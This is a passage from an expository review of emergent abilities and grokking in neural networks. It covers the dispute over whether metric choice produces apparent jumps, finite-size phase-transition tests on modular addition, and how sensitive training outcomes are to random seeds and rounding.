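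The best-known dispute about scoring concerns language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

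Their argument starts from a model with N weights whose average loss per digit falls smoothly, as (c/N)^a for some positive constants c and a. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right digit, so the probability of getting all L digits right is about

e^(−L(c/N)^a).

On a logarithmic axis, this curve has the same shape for every L. Multiplying the loss by ten has the same effect as shrinking the model by a factor of 10^(1/a), so scoring ten digits together moves the curve towards larger models without making it steeper. The experiment then covers a different part of the curve. Models that are already high on the curve for single digits may still be on its flat part for ten-digit answers.

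Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. They rescored the same answers by how many symbols had to be added, deleted or replaced to correct them, and performance improved smoothly with model size.

Small test sets made the jumps look sharper. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten. With more questions, every model scored above chance, even when only fully correct answers counted. The models also came in only four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next largest.

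In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the abilities that Wei had listed as emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

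### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

Some jumps remain even with smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested language models at different points in training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a certain level. This is stronger evidence against the objection about scoring than against the one about axes, because training loss usually falls more and more slowly, so a short distance on a loss axis can cover much of the training.

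*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) avoids both problems by using continuous statistics and an ordinary axis. It reports that several of these statistics changed abruptly within the same few passes through the data, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual at that point. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, and it remains unclear which of the others reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism.

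Smooth scoring does not necessarily make an ability predictable either. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei argues that emergence matters partly because it is hard to extrapolate from smaller models. A researcher who knows only that small models fail at a task cannot tell how large a model must be to succeed. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) argue that the shape of the curve is the wrong test for emergence. They find an ability most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it, and note that researchers have not checked most reported abilities for one. The angle-adding circuit for modular addition is such a mechanism.

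In most grokking experiments, each answer is a single symbol, so the argument about long answers does not apply. A milder effect remains, because an answer counts as right only when its score is the highest, and its score can rise for some time before that. Test loss would show such a rise. In a network that Ootani trained on addition modulo 10, the loss on new questions stayed near 2.30 (ln 10, the loss from giving all ten answers equal probability) for several hundred passes through the data, then fell sharply. The outputs therefore changed late, although measurements inside a network can show progress earlier. The argument about axes applies equally to single-symbol tasks.

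### What physicists require of a phase transition

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like the freezing of water. Physicists identify phase transitions by comparing systems of increasing size, because a system of limited size always changes smoothly, even when the curve is steep. The change is a phase transition if it becomes ever steeper and would be a true break in an infinitely large system, and a crossover if the steepness levels off. Zhao similarly defines emergence in neural networks as a sharp change in the limit of a series of smooth curves.

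The learner that eliminates candidate parities passes this test. Its jump takes about eight examples, whether it comes at 14 examples or at 33. That is more than half the threshold in the first case but only about a quarter in the second, and the fraction keeps shrinking as the number of candidates grows. The formula of Schaeffer and colleagues fails the test if longer answers count as larger systems, because its curve doesn't get steeper on a logarithmic axis as answers get longer.

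### A finite-size test of grokking

Bi and colleagues applied the physicists' test to addition modulo p, using the prime p as the system size. They kept the transformer and its training settings fixed, so increasing p gave the same learner a larger version of the same task. Widening the network would have changed the learner.

The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 15% to 80% of the table, with 50 runs for each combination, or 6,500 in all. The 50 runs shared one training set and differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights. A second sweep used 11 more closely spaced fractions around the change, from 36% to 46%, and six primes from 149 to 397, four of which were in the first sweep.

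For each run, they recorded the network's internal activity on held-out pairs and found the directions in which it varied most. Their spectral measure is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variation in the five strongest directions to the variation in all the others. If the five strongest hold 99% of the variation, the ratio is 99 and the measure is 4.6. A high value is a sign that the network has replaced scattered, memorised responses with an orderly representation of the numbers. The measure rose as the training fraction grew, and it rose over a narrower range of fractions for larger primes.

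The next test looks at how much the 50 runs differ from one another. If m is the spectral measure of a run and the averages are over runs, Bi and colleagues calculate

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) / (3 × (average of m²)²).

This is ⅔ if all runs have the same m, and falls as the values of m spread out. At a phase transition, the relative spread should not depend on the size of the system, so the curves of U for different primes should cross at one training fraction. The crossings clustered around 39% in the first sweep, within a range of 5.7 percentage points, and around 42% in the second, within a range of 1.9 points. They did not drift significantly with p in either sweep. These figures include only the main group of crossings, and the curves also crossed elsewhere.

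The last test uses the peak in the variance between runs. Near a phase transition, small random differences have large effects, which grow with the size of the system, so the peak should keep growing as a power of p. In a crossover, it should level off. Bi and colleagues fitted one formula of each kind to the peaks and compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that is lower for a better fit and rises with each adjustable number. Both formulas had two adjustable numbers, so only the fit affected the comparison. The power law's AIC was lower by 11.4 in the first sweep and by 16.8 in the second. If each prime contributed one peak, the squared errors of the levelling-off formula were about 2.4 times as large as those of the power law in the first sweep, and about 16 times as large in the second.

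These differences are large, but they are evidence against only one kind of crossover. The levelling-off formula is a constant times 1 − e^(−bp), which cannot grow faster than proportionally to p. If the peaks grew faster than that up to p = 397 and levelled off later, the power law would still fit better. Bi and colleagues say that they tested a simple alternative, not every possible crossover. In the first sweep, the results for subtraction and multiplication also favoured the power law, by 9.2 and 8.7.

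It is not yet clear whether the transition is first-order or continuous. Two distinct states can coexist at the boundary of a first-order transition, such as freezing, but not at that of a continuous one. Near a first-order boundary, the runs should split into two groups, and the lowest value of U should become clearly negative as p grows. The lowest value, extrapolated to infinitely large p, was about 0 in the first sweep, which suggests a continuous transition, but −0.67 in the second, which suggests a first-order one. However, the runs formed a single group even for the two largest primes.

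The range of sizes is also small. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and Bi and colleagues could not reliably estimate the exponents that physicists use to classify transitions. This test could also be affected by the constant network size and fixed number of steps, which may raise the threshold for larger tables. If more runs at large p were unfinished when training stopped, the results would vary more between runs, which alone could make the peak grow. Testing larger primes with a longer training limit would help to settle this. For now, the result is good evidence that the change sharpens between p = 53 and p = 397 in one type of transformer, and weaker evidence about what happens beyond that.

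Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, also describes a phase transition, but measures a different quantity, how far disturbances in the gradients spread through the network. Wang trained networks of different sizes on the parity of two bits and found that this spread changed when accuracy jumped. Because all four possible inputs were in the training set, the experiment shows a sudden change in learning, but not a late change from memorising to generalising.

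### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

On a task with ten possible answers, an average test accuracy of 55% can mean that every network is right about half the time, or that half the networks have learned the rule and the others are guessing. The second case is common near a data threshold, as with the fast and slow learners on pointer value retrieval. The average then rises gradually with more data because a growing share of runs succeeds, although hardly any run ends with intermediate accuracy.

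Training only one network at each training set size can make a gradual rise in the probability of success look like a sudden jump. Suppose that probability is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five sizes. With one run at each size, test accuracy would jump from chance level to 100%, possibly more than once, at sizes that depend on luck. Averaging over runs, however, can hide real jumps. Ootani's ten runs on addition modulo 10 jumped at different times, between about 320 and 760 passes through the data, so their average would rise much more slowly than any single run.

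Ootani measured how little it takes to change the outcome of a run with this network of about 12,000 weights. A run counted as a success if its accuracy on new questions reached 70%. A computer can split a long sum among several processor threads, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding errors in the last digits. Ootani repeated training with the same seeds, data and starting weights, changing only the number of threads or the type of processor:

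| Change | Seeds | Successes | Seeds with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thread or four | 300 | 74 and 81 | 49 |
| CPU or GPU | 100 | 86 and 85 | 19 |

Rounding alone decided whether about one network in six learned the rule, but it had no detectable effect on how many did. One network went from 80% accuracy to 0%, and another from 25% to 100%. (The two experiments have different success rates because the second used stronger weight decay.)

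Before running these comparisons, Ootani had found that using more threads seemed to cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and using a GPU seemed to cut it to 45%. Both effects disappeared when Ootani compared the same seeds. Even with ten runs, the success rate is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so small differences between tasks or moduli mean little. The main results held when Ootani moved the success cutoff to 60% and 80%, although the number of seeds affected by the change of processor ranged from 8 to 23. It is unknown whether much larger networks are as sensitive to rounding.

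Training seems to be most sensitive to small disturbances around the jump. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked how much probability a transformer gave to the right answers while it learned modular addition. They fitted a simple linear model to short stretches of training. The model fitted worst around the time of grokking, and in the stretches where it fitted badly, a small disturbance pushed training about three times as far off course as elsewhere. The method is weak as an early warning, because at the chosen setting it flagged four of the five runs that grokked but also half of the 12 that did not.

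### Random outcomes in language models

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how the spread between runs changes with model size. They trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As model size increased, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Average accuracy and the share of runs with at least some success rose much more gradually.

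One change was sudden even across all the seeds. Networks with fewer than three layers never managed the longer numbers, but with three layers, a group of runs was highly successful. Zhao, Qin and colleagues interpret three layers as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed until the networks were larger, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

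The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any digit of the answer. This result contradicts both the view that jumps are only a matter of scoring and the view that an ability switches on at one fixed size.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would have been too expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained 80 such copies on each of several mixtures of news text and exam questions with four possible answers. For the model with half a billion weights, the outcome depended on the share of exam questions:

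| Exam questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or more for all |

Guessing gives 25%, so the copies near 0% were not producing answers in the required form. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the two groups were also visible in the loss, but the loss on the training text formed a single smooth group. All copies of a model three times as large reached about 25% or more with the same mixture.

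The jump from the lower group to the upper one therefore comes mostly from learning to answer in the right format, which is a much simpler rule than the subject matter of an exam. The copies also shared nearly all of their starting weights. Models trained separately from scratch might vary more, or less if their training data contained many examples of the format.
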